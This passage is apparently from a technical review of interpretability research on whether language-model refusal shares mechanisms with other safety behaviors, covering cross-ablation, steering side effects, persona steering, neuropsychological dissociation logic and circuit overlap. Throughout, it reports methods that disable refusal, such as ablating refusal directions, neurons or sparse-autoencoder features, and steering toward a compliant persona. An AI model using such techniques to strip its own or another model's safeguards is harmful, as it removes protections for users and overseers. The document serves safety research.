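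A different safety direction passes the check. Ablating it in Gemma cut refusal from 100% to 15% or less in all seven safety and content-policy categories, and to between 34 and 45% in the other four. Disabling safety refusals therefore also removed more than half, but not all, of the refusals unrelated to safety. This is good evidence of partial sharing when safety refusals are the ones disabled. The reverse effect is unknown, because none of the four directions unrelated to safety removed more than 5% of its own group's refusals in Gemma.

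### A shared core and a specialized tail

Joad and colleagues explain these results by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core set of features and that each kind also uses some features of its own. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features at each of three layers of Gemma. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features whose firing rate was highest on refused prompts relative to answered ones. Any two lists shared between 731 and 977 features, whereas two random lists would share about 61. The features specific to one kind of refusal included some for harassment and some for requests to transcribe audio.

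The size of the core is uncertain. The paper reports that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists. That is impossible if the pairwise counts are correct, because a feature in all eleven lists is also in every pair of lists, and some pairs share fewer than 800. The lists may also be too long. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder of the same size on the same model, and only about 91 of its features were active on a typical token. A list of 1,000 could easily include many features that barely distinguish refusals from answers, and these may account for some of the overlap.

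Still, a shared core and a tail specific to each kind of refusal would explain why steering suggests more sharing than ablation does. Suppose the direction for refusal of kind k is c + tₖ, where c is the core and tₖ is the tail for that kind. Let c and every tₖ have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another, so that any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever its activations contain more than 0.4 units of c.

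Adding enough of any direction pushes c above the threshold, so steering along all of them causes refusal. Now take a request of kind 2, with activations c + t₂, and ablate the direction for kind 1:

(c + t₂) − ½(c + t₁) = ½c + t₂ − ½t₁

Half of the common part remains, which is above the threshold, so the model still refuses. Averaging all eleven directions gives c + s, where s is the average of the specific parts. Ablating this average removes the common part completely:

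(c + t₂) − (c + s) = t₂ − s

In this example, steering along a direction can cause every kind of refusal, but ablating the same direction disables only one kind. Steering shows only that a direction can trigger a behavior. Ablation tests whether the behavior depends on that direction, so it is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether one safeguard survives the loss of another.

The example is much simpler than a real model. In it, ablating a category's own direction always stops that kind of refusal, but for most of Gemma's single-category directions, it did not. Real models can probably also produce refusals through pathways that the example leaves out.

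### Two kinds of refusal that partly dissociate

Khindkar and Povarova measured all four cells of a cross-ablation table for Gemma-2-9B. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. For each kind of refusal, they selected the 250 features most associated with it and set them to zero at layer 20.

The unmodified model refused every prompt of both kinds. Ablating the features for harmful requests reduced refusal of those requests to 55% but left refusal to reveal the system prompt at 100%. Ablating the features for system-prompt requests reduced refusal of those requests to 35% but left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. The normalized cross-effects are therefore 0/65 = 0 and 5/45 = 0.11. Ablating random features changed neither rate, and the model continued to answer ordinary factual questions.

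This looks like a double dissociation, but the evidence is weak. Each cell had only 10 to 20 prompts, so the difference between 100% and 95% is one prompt. Even if none of 20 prompts changes, the true rate of change could plausibly be as high as 14%.

The second half of the dissociation also depends on what counts as a refusal. The rates above come from a classifier that detects characteristic phrases. Khindkar and Povarova also had another model rate each answer's compliance from 0 to 5. Ablating the features for harmful requests raised compliance with those requests by 0.85, while ablating the features for system-prompt requests raised compliance with those by only 0.20, with a confidence interval that included zero. After the second ablation, many formal refusals became evasive replies that still revealed nothing, so it seems to have changed mainly how the model declined.

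The result also depended on the layer. At layer 31, ablating the features for harmful requests raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 and with system-prompt requests by 0.65. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the two kinds of refusal probably have distinct circuits. The effect at layer 31 fits equally well with two separate routes that meet at a common stage near the output. That would help explain why Joad and colleagues found more sharing in the same model. They removed a direction at every layer, which would also disrupt a common late stage. A claim that two behaviors are independent should therefore specify the layers where the researcher intervened.

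### Side effects across 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues built much larger cross-effect tables for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 67 behaviors as columns, ranging from giving examples to detecting harmful intent. They steered the models instead of ablating directions, so their tables show which behaviors can influence one another and may overstate how much they depend on one another in normal use.

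Ong and colleagues first checked whether steering each behavior changed that behavior in the intended direction. Between 15 and 20 of the 67 behaviors failed this check, depending on the model, and were used only as columns in the table. For the rest, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, with four samples at each. A separate model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a line to each behavior's scores against steering strength and used the average slope as the table entry.

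Between 33% and 50% of the tested effects were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal steering strength. So the side effects are real, but their number depends on which behavior is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

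One pattern, running from elaborate answers with examples and explanations to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model's table. In cross-ablation, two safety behaviors could therefore rise or fall together simply because an intervention made the answers longer or shorter. For example, a model pushed toward brief answers might leave out both its warnings and its admissions of uncertainty. Measuring the length and style of the answers alongside the two behaviors would help detect this. However, roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

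The effects were often asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviors where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Any symmetric measure, such as cosine similarity, gives the same prediction for both effects, so at least one prediction must have the wrong sign when the effects are opposite. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried, an adjusted form of cosine, explained at most 23% of the variation in the effects.

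Their own forecasting method shows how the asymmetry can arise. They represented each behavior by two vectors: v, which produces the behavior when added to the activations, and r, which detects it at a later layer. A matrix W approximates how the layers in between transform the activations. The predicted effects are then

effect of A on B ≈ r_B · (W v_A)

effect of B on A ≈ r_A · (W v_B)

These involve different vectors, so they need not be equal. Using only data from unsteered runs, the method predicted the correct sign for 68 to 78% of the effects it ranked as largest, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

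### Refusal downstream of a persona

Dependence can be one-way. If a model's persona influences whether it refuses, changing the persona changes refusal, but disabling refusal may leave the persona unchanged. Zhong and Li argue that refusal depends on persona in this way. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward a compliant persona almost eliminated refusal, even though the persona and refusal directions were close to orthogonal.

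Zhong and Li steered toward the persona at layer 20 and added the refusal direction at other layers to find where this happened. Adding it earlier, at layer 14, left Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts at 3%. Adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 43%, and adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised it to 66%. Qwen2.5-7B refused 69% of the prompts without steering, 23% with the early addition, and 70% with the addition at layer 22. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal but that the persona blocks its expression in the later layers.

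The failed early rescue is weaker evidence than it appears. A safety classifier labeled 98% of Llama's answers in that condition unsafe, but another judge found almost no useful harmful information in them. As Zhong and Li acknowledge, the combined intervention may have damaged the answers in some other way. Removing the persona direction at layer 22, as described earlier, is a better test, and it restored most of Llama's refusals. In Qwen, the same step raised the refusal rate from 32% to 76%. Removing a random direction left it at 32%, but a random direction is a weak control for the reason given above.

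Some of the dependence may also come from the contrasting prompts used to build the persona direction, which told the model either to share everything it knew or to "refuse to share any substantive information". A direction computed from instructions about refusing could be expected to affect refusal, even if a direction for a more general persona would not.

Zhong and Li also did not test whether ablating refusal changes the persona, or whether removing the persona direction from an unsteered model changes refusal. The chain plausibly explains their results, but they measured only one of the two cross-effects. A developer who relied on refusal would still have reason to worry, because in the effect they measured, changing the persona disables refusal.

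### Scoring the total side effect

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, summarized the side effects of an intervention in a single number. They tested five ways of changing refusal, hallucination and bias in three models, and measured the results on 18 datasets. Their entanglement score is the root-mean-square change on the n datasets outside the target category:

entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (score after − score before)² ]

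If three other scores change by +12, −12 and 0 points, the entanglement is √(288/3), or 9.8 points. It would be the same if both 12-point changes were losses. Entanglement is useful for choosing the method with the smallest total side effect, but a researcher who wants to know whether two particular behaviors share a mechanism needs the individual changes and their signs.

Those entries show that removing refusal also changes other behaviors. It most consistently increased sycophancy and the tendency to prolong conversations unnecessarily, while reasoning changed very little in any of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it also severely worsened explicit bias and moral judgment, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the effects on both were negligible. A cross-effect measured in one model therefore does not reliably predict the effect in another.

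Steering that made Llama contradict its source material less often also made it comply with some harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. This happened even when Siu and colleagues applied the steering only to prompts that resembled the intended targets. They describe these effects without claiming to have identified the mechanism. One possible explanation is that steering disrupts the model more generally. The researchers normally rejected any intervention that changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions too much, and dropping this filter often more than doubled the entanglement of refusal and hallucination steering.

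A single column may also combine several behaviors. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues separated agreement with a user's false claims, agreement with true ones, and excessive praise. They computed a direction for each and found that they could strengthen or weaken any one with little effect on the other two. If ablating refusal affected praise but not agreement with false claims, a test that mixed the two would show a moderate cross-effect on sycophancy, understating the effect on praise and overstating the effect on agreement.

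## What an ablation result does and does not prove

If a model still admits ignorance after a researcher ablates refusal, the two behaviors may have separate mechanisms. Neuropsychologists make the same kind of inference from brain injuries that impair one ability and spare another, and have argued for decades about when it is justified. Most of what they learned applies to language models, but ablation in a neural network also has its own problems.

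### Single and double dissociation

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the method to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed temporal lobe injuries that impair the ability to tell things apart by sight. If such an injury leaves touch intact, the result is a single dissociation. Teuber pointed out that this might only mean that sight is more vulnerable to the same damage. Better evidence would be an injury in a different place that impaired touch and spared sight. The two results together form a double dissociation.

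A well-known example comes from memory research. After brain surgery, patient HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. Patient KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Under most theories at the time, information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. KF's case suggested another route.

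Shallice, in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, lists differences in resources among the artefacts that can mislead such studies. Suppose that refusing and admitting ignorance both depend on one group of features. Refusal weakens steadily as a researcher removes them, while admitting ignorance is easier and holds up until most of them are gone:

| Shared features remaining | Refuses harmful requests | Admits ignorance |
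|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 80% |
| 70% | 65% | 78% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% |

A researcher who removed 30% of the features would see refusal fall by 30 points and admissions of ignorance by only 2. This result is a single dissociation, even though the two behaviors share their entire mechanism.

The table also appears to show the reverse, since admitting ignorance has fallen further than refusal when 30% of the features are left. Shallice therefore required a crossover, in which behavior A works better after the first intervention than after the second, and behavior B works better after the second than after the first. The results in the table don't meet this requirement, because removing more features makes both behaviors worse.

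Two interventions produce a crossover when behavior A works better after the first and behavior B works better after the second. A single shared resource cannot produce this if losing more of it never improves either behavior. If A works better after the first intervention, that intervention must have left more of the resource, so B must also work at least as well after it. The two kinds of refusal that Khindkar and Povarova compared do cross over, because each was lower after the ablation aimed at it than after the other one, so such a resource cannot explain their result unless the crossover is due to sampling error.

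### Double dissociations without separate modules

Ruling out the possibility that both tasks depend on a single resource still leaves several explanations. As Davies notes, two systems may share some parts but not others. Or both tasks may use the same two parts but rely on them to different degrees.

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, showed how a double dissociation can arise without separate modules in a connectionist network, a small simulated neural network used to model the mind. The model concerned two patients with reading disorders. One correctly read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. This is a double dissociation with a crossover, and the obvious explanation is that the brain has separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

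As Bullinaria (2005) describes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, the network learned 40 words, converting spelling into meaning and meaning into pronunciation. A set of "clean-up" units, connected in a loop with the units for meaning, helped the network settle on the correct meaning. Concrete and abstract words both used this loop and the direct connections from spelling. Concrete words used the loop more because they had more features of meaning, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections. Cutting the direct connections therefore impaired abstract words more, and cutting the connections to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more.

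Bullinaria argues that the disagreement is mainly about whether to call the two damaged sites modules, since they did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. That seems right. A double dissociation is evidence that each behavior relies on something the other needs less, but not that the behaviors share nothing. Refusing and admitting ignorance could show a double dissociation and still depend on a common stage, and an attack on that stage would defeat both.

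The two interventions may also be of different kinds. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained one network to form the past tense of regular and irregular verbs. When they removed 80% of the connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular ones right. When they left the network intact but often hid the regular ending from it during training, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones right. One system handled both kinds of verb, and the second impairment was in the training data, but someone who saw only the scores might infer a separate system for each kind.

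Some double dissociations are due to chance. Plaut found that lesions of the same size could have quite different effects. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* describes how damage to either site in Plaut's model could impair abstract words more in some cases and concrete words more in others. Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network were just the tails of a bell curve. Bullinaria found that small networks are especially prone to false double dissociations because each unit has a large effect on the output. The problem disappeared when the network had tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required.

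A researcher who ablates hundreds of features one at a time and reports the two with the most opposite effects is selecting extreme results, which may partly reflect chance. To correct for this, the researcher can choose the ablations using one set of prompts, test them on another, and report the effects of every ablation tried.

### Separate modifiability

Sternberg's *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* proposes a stricter criterion. Two parts of a process are separately modifiable if one factor changes part A but not part B, and another factor changes B but not A. The factors need not cause damage, so steering that strengthens a behavior would also count. But the researcher must show that each factor leaves the other part unchanged, which is harder than showing that the other part changes less.

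Sternberg (1999) also distinguishes pure measures, which reflect only one part of a process, from composite measures, which reflect several. A refusal rate is composite because it reflects every stage from detecting harm to wording the answer. An intervention could weaken the detector without changing the refusal rate if the remaining signal were strong enough to trigger refusal. Measuring the internal harmfulness signal as well as the refusal rate would reveal the weakening.

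Sternberg reasons from modules to the data they should produce. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011) points out that experimenters usually need to do the reverse and infer from the data whether there is more than one module. That inference is weaker because other systems may produce the same data.

Researchers have tested the inference on machines whose design they already knew. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated the chip used in an early game console and disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games. These transistors performed simple operations, such as part of an addition, that many programs could use, so they were not specialized for that game. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* similarly concludes, from systematic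 damage to a simple electrical system, that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's modules even when it has them.

Jonas and Kording's result also shows why testing only a few behaviors can mislead. If ablating a component stops a model from refusing but not from admitting ignorance, the component may be specific to refusal, or it may be a general one that the model didn't need for the ignorance questions tested. Testing the same ablation on many unrelated tasks helps distinguish these two cases.

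### Incomplete ablation

An ablation that weakens its target behavior may still be too weak to test a second one. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing one refusal direction reduced refusal of harmful requests from 57.5% to 0% in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. If another behavior had stayed the same in Llama, that would have been weak evidence that the two behaviors have separate mechanisms, because much of the refusal mechanism was still working. The normalized cross-effect does not correct for this, because it does not reflect how thoroughly the researcher disabled A.

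The paper also tested a second behavior, moral judgment, with 48 scenarios in which the model had to choose between two answers. In Llama, accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the ablation, while random ablations of the same size left it at about 75%. In OLMo and Qwen, accuracy stayed within the range produced by removing random directions.

The best check is a dose-response curve, which shows how both behaviors change as the ablation gets stronger. At half strength, Llama answered four fewer moral scenarios correctly but still refused 90% of harmful requests. At full strength, it answered seven fewer correctly and refused 47.5%. Testing only half strength would have suggested that ablating the refusal direction impairs moral judgment but not refusal. The paper's explanation is that Llama's refusal draws on broad moral content, so the refusal direction includes some of what moral judgment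 uses. The half-strength result is suggestive at best, because the test had only 48 scenarios.

A curve of effect against the number of neurons ablated can also show that an ablation had little effect only because it removed too few neurons. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) studied neurons in the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-4B, which process each token separately. It measured refusal by the logit gap, the average score the model gives to first words such as "Sorry" minus the average for words such as "Sure". On 200 harmful prompts, ablating the 10 highest-ranked neurons reduced the gap by only 1.8%. Ablating 20 reduced it by 40%, 50 by 57% and 200 by 71%, while ablating 50 random neurons had almost no effect.

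If refusal falls to zero and admissions of ignorance stay level along the whole curve, a resource artefact becomes much less likely. An artefact is still possible if admitting ignorance uses very little of the shared resource.

### Backup components

Neuropsychologists generally assume that brain damage can remove parts of the mind but cannot add new ones. Davies notes that a patient may still compensate by using intact parts in a new way. Similarly, when an ablation removes one component of a neural network, another may become active and take over its function within the same run, with no further training. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

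A backup component can make a shared component look unnecessary for one of the behaviors. Suppose that refusing and admitting ignorance both normally use component P, but only admitting ignorance has a backup, Q. Ablating P stops refusal and leaves admissions of ignorance intact, so P appears to be used only for refusal.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found evidence of such backups for refusal. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 861 harmful prompts and looked for small sets of sparse-autoencoder features whose ablation made the models comply. Many of the features they found (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma) were inactive on those prompts. Ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, but leaving these features out of the ablation reduced the number of successful attacks from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103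 in Gemma. They concluded that ablating the active features had switched the inactive ones on.

It is less clear that the dormant features are a backup for recognizing harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on formatting tokens after the ablation, almost always on the marker that opens every text. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at that marker cannot depend on the request that follows. These features may have been responding to the disturbance caused by the ablation. Such features can still affect refusal. When Prakash and colleagues forced the corresponding features on in Gemma, it refused to discuss the benefits of meditation and called it illegal. Doing the same in Llama garbled its answers.

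The way to expose a backup is to ablate the components together and test for an interaction. If Δ is the reduction in a behavior, then

interaction = Δ(P and Q) − Δ(P) − Δ(Q)

If ablating P alone reduces admissions of ignorance by 2 points, Q alone by 3 and both by 70, the interaction is 65 points. Brain injuries show a similar pattern. *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* (Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues) notes that damage to one side often has little or no effect, while damage to both sides can be catastrophic, even when the total extent is the same. The paper reports the same difference in a simulated network with no task-specific modules.

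It is better to measure the interaction on a continuous scale than on refusal rates, because refusal rates can make additive effects look like one component backing up the other. Suppose a model refuses whenever its logit gap is above zero, the gap is 10, and ablating either component lowers it by 6. Either ablation alone leaves a gap of 4, so the model still refuses. Both together bring the gap to -2, so it stops refusing, even though the effects only add up and neither component has taken over from the other.

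Liu and colleagues ran this test on the gap. For pairs of important neurons in Qwen3-4B with measurable effects, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by about 2% on average. Their top 50 neurons included 22 that promoted refusal and 28 that suppressed compliance, and ablating both groups had an effect within 13% of the sum. These results show little sign of backup among these neurons. The test could not detect a backup elsewhere in the network, so it helps to record what becomes active after one ablation and include it in the next ablation.

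A backup is still useful to a developer, because the model will continue to admit ignorance if an attack suppresses only P. It may not do so if an attack suppresses both P and Q.

### Activations outside their normal range

Ablation can also make separate mechanisms look shared. Suppose the component of the activations along the refusal direction averages 10 on harmful prompts and 6 on harmless ones. The standard ablation sets it to 0, a value that may never have occurred in training. Later layers may then work badly in general, and the model may stop admitting ignorance even though that behavior doesn't depend on the refusal direction.

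A gentler ablation would set the component to its average on harmless prompts, which is 6, or to its value on a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Both methods remove the information that the request is harmful but keep the component in its normal range. If the model stops admitting ignorance when the component is set to 0 but still does so when it is set to 6, general disruption is the more likely explanation.

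Signs of disruption often appear in the model's output. In *Perturbation Probing*, ablating 50 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B changed 5 of 12 refusals into compliance. Ablating 1,000 changed all 12, but about half the answers were degraded, and one contained the string "stalkersrepresentonline". In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, only one direction removed most refusals from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and it did so by making the output incoherent.

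Coherent text is not enough to show that an ablation worked as intended. The same paper ablated refusal in OLMo in two ways. One edited the weights of a single layer so that they could no longer write along the refusal direction, which eliminated refusal. The other removed the direction from the activations at the output of a single layer, which raised refusal from 62% to 78%. In this second ablation, the model switched from compliance to refusal on 33 of 100 harmful requests and from refusal to compliance on 17, all with coherent answers. Removing random directions caused no switches. The paper treats these as two ablations of the same direction, but they acted at different layers, so the type of ablation may not be the only reason for the difference.

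Moral judgment barely changed after either ablation. This is evidence of a dissociation in the first case, where refusal disappeared, but not in the second, where refusal became more common. Activation-level ablation of a moral judgment direction also raised refusal, from 62% to 74%, which might suggest that judgment influences refusal. But ablating the refusal direction the same way had a similar effect, so the increase may not be specific to judgment. Results that hold for several types of ablation are much more convincing.

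### Patching a pathway the model does not use

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. To test whether a direction carries the information that a request is harmful, a researcher runs the model on a harmless request but replaces the activations' component along that direction with its value from a run on a harmful one. If the model refuses, the direction appears to carry the information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this appearance can be an illusion.

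Take two perpendicular directions of length one. Direction d differs between harmful and harmless requests, but later layers ignore it. Direction p can cause refusal, but it is dormant: its component is zero on both kinds of request. Let the activations be d on a harmful request and −d on a harmless one, and let v = (d + p)/√2. Patching the component along v from the harmful run into the harmless one gives

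x′ = −d + (2d · v) v = −d + (d + p) = p

The model refuses because the patch has activated p. The direction v therefore seems to control whether the model refuses, although the model normally refuses without using d or p. If p also caused the model to admit ignorance, the two behaviors would seem to share a mechanism in this test, even though neither normally uses p. Ablating v can mislead in a similar way, because it turns d into ½d − ½p.

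The check is to remove the part of v that later layers ignore and then patch again. In this example only p remains, and p is zero in both runs, so the second patch does nothing. Patching a direction that the model really uses would still have an effect.

A difference of means is relatively safe from this illusion, because it cannot include p if p is the same on both sets of prompts. Directions found by optimizing for an effect on behavior, such as those of Wollschläger and colleagues, are at greater risk. A random control does not remove the risk, because a random subspace would seldom contain much of a dormant pathway. When *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* patched moral content between matched requests, random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect on the refusal signal, which shows only that patching in general was not responsible for the paper's result.

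### Measuring wording instead of content

An ablation may change how a model refuses without making it comply. Liu and colleagues ablated their 50 neurons, 0.014% of the feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-4B, and tested the model on 520 harmful prompts. The form of the response changed on 80% of the prompts. In 57% of cases, the model replaced a standard refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical. The model complied only three times, each time with disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses.

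The same paper reports a quite different result on the prompts used to find the neurons, where the same kind of ablation changed 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. Besides using different prompts, that test generated only 60 tokens per answer. At that length, a discussion of an illegal act that opens without a refusal could easily be mistaken for compliance, which may explain much of the gap.

A cross-ablation experiment could produce a false dissociation if the ablation removes the wording of refusals but the model still withholds harmful help. A phrase detector would register refusal as disabled, and if the model continued to admit ignorance, the two behaviors would look independent. The opposite error is also possible if both behaviors share the stage that words the answer, because the detector would register both as disabled when that stage is ablated.

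An ablation study should score the content of the model's answers rather than search them for set phrases. Prakash and colleagues used a classifier trained to identify harmful content, because a list of refusal phrases can never be complete. For admissions of ignorance, the equivalent check is whether the model made up an answer. A reply that invents nothing should count as a success even if it never says "I don't know", and an apology followed by a fictitious biography should count as a failure.

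## Comparing circuits and attribution graphs

Cross-ablation can show that disabling one behavior damages another, but not which parts of the network the two share. To find those parts, a researcher can extract a circuit for each behavior and compare them. Extraction now takes little compute because gradient-based methods estimate the importance of every connection at once. Interpreting the overlap is harder because the amount of overlap depends on the size of the circuits, the units they consist of and the method used to find them.

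### Extracting a circuit

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so it can influence every later component. Researchers call the connection from one component to a later one an edge. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 edges.

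Extraction starts with pairs of inputs, a clean one that produces the behavior and a corrupted one that is as similar as possible but does not. For admitting ignorance, the clean input might be the question "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" and the corrupted input the same question about Michael Jordan. The researcher also chooses a metric M, such as the model's score for words that begin an admission of ignorance minus its score for words that begin an answer.

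The direct way to test an edge is to run the model on the clean input, give that one edge the value it had on the corrupted input, and see how much M changes. This takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the changes from two forward runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect of edge u → v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of component u on the clean and corrupted inputs, and the gradient ∇ᵥM is the rate at which M changes with the input to v. If corruption lowers u's output by 2 units along some direction, and each unit in that direction adds 0.3 to M, the estimated effect is −0.6.

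The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest effects, usually ignoring the sign so that edges working against the behavior also count. To check the result, the researcher runs the model on the clean input with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit, and calculates

faithfulness = [M(circuit) − M(corrupted)] / [M(clean) − M(corrupted)]

A value of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the whole behavior. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) set 0.85 as the threshold for a faithful circuit. They also fixed a weakness of the estimate. A gradient describes only small changes, so an important edge can score near zero if M is flat at the clean input. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In tests on matching verbs to subjects in GPT-2 small, the original method gave completely unfaithful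 circuits until the circuits were allowed 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG avoided this failure.

The choice of corrupted input determines which stages of a behavior the circuit can include. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, extracted refusal circuits for five categories of harm: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. Both inputs in a pair contained the same harmful request, followed by the opening of a refusal in the clean input and the opening of a compliant answer in the corrupted one. Because a language model processes text from left to right, its activations on the request were identical in both runs, so a component would get no credit for detecting harm there.

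Kasliwal and colleagues report that the circuits for the five categories overlapped substantially. This is reasonable evidence that different refusals share later stages, but not that they share a detector. The overlap may be partly artificial, because the openings for all five categories came from the same two lists.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and its nodes are features instead of whole components. To build one, researchers first train a transcoder, a network that reproduces the output of each feed-forward block using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks, so the same feature need not reappear as a node in every layer.

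The researcher runs the model on the prompt, then fixes its attention patterns and certain other quantities at the values they took. This makes the influence of one feature on another linear and easy to calculate. The full graph is far too large to read, so the last step is to prune it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues kept the features that together accounted for 80% of the effect on the output, and then the edges that accounted for 95% of the effect that remained. Lindsey and colleagues used the same general kind of graph to trace the question about Michael Batkin.

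The features never reproduce the model exactly. Researchers add the difference back as an error term, so the output stays the same, but the graph does not explain where the error comes from. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B into features, which left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. If two behaviors share a cause that lies in the error, their graphs can look separate.

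Most attribution graphs show why the model gave a high score to a particular next token. This is a problem for comparing refusals with admissions of ignorance, because both often begin with "I", and both graphs would include whatever promotes that word. Palit and colleagues instead traced the score of a linear probe for a concept such as toxicity. When they removed the features in Gemma-2-2B that appeared only in the graph for the toxicity probe, the average probe score fell from 103 to 41, but the next token never changed. Removing the features that appeared only in the graph for the next token changed that token on every prompt and left the probe score at 102.

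Recognizing toxicity and choosing the next word relied on largely different features, even on the same prompts. A researcher who wants to know whether two behaviors share a detector should therefore trace both graphs from probes, such as one for harmfulness and one for missing knowledge. Tracing both from the next token is better for finding out whether they share a response.

### Combining many prompts

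A graph for one bomb-making request contains features for bombs, which are of little use for understanding refusal in general. Researchers therefore combine results from many prompts before comparing behaviors. Kasliwal and colleagues averaged each part's absolute score over all prompts and kept the parts with the highest averages. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each prompt and kept the parts that appeared in at least a given share of the circuits, usually half.

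Averaging and voting can give quite different results. Suppose one feature scores 50 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 3 on every prompt. Their averages are 5 and 3, so averaging ranks the first higher, but a 50% vote drops the first and keeps the second. For refusal, voting would tend to remove features for particular kinds of harm and keep general ones, which are more likely to be shared with other behaviors.

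Voting works well only if the same parts recur across prompts. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The parts that passed a 50% vote made up a median of 89% of each prompt's circuit when the units were whole components, but only 4% when the units were individual neurons.

Features that recur across prompts may also contribute little to the behavior. In one task, the model should complete a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with "Frodo". In Gemma-2-2B, 256 features passed the vote on this task, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated the top features for each individual prompt, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the recurring features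 represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A consensus graph for refusal could similarly consist of features for the chat format and miss the ones that trigger the refusal. It is therefore worth ablating the combined circuit before comparing it with another.

### Jaccard overlap and its chance level

The usual measure of how much two circuits share is Jaccard overlap, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

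J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard overlap between two circuits is 0 when they have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Values in between are lower than many people expect. For example, two circuits of equal size that share two-thirds of their parts have an overlap of 0.5.

Even random circuits overlap. If each contains a fraction q of all the parts, they share a fraction q² on average, and together they cover 2q − q². Dividing gives

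chance overlap ≈ q / (2 − q)

Two random circuits of 200 parts each in a 1,000-part network share about 40 parts and cover about 360 between them, so the overlap expected by chance is 40/360, or about 0.11. If each circuit contains 10% of the parts, the chance level is 0.05. Kasliwal and colleagues kept the top 15% or 20% of the units they scored, which gives chance levels of 0.08 and 0.11.

This formula assumes that every part is equally likely to be in a circuit, which is rarely true. The refusal circuits that Kasliwal and colleagues found were dense in the early layers and the last layer, and sparse in between. Suppose two circuits each contain 20% of the network's parts, all from the same 40% of the network. Each circuit then contains half the parts in that region, so random circuits would overlap by 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, which is three times the simple chance level. A better baseline keeps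 the number of parts each circuit has in each layer and randomizes which parts they are.

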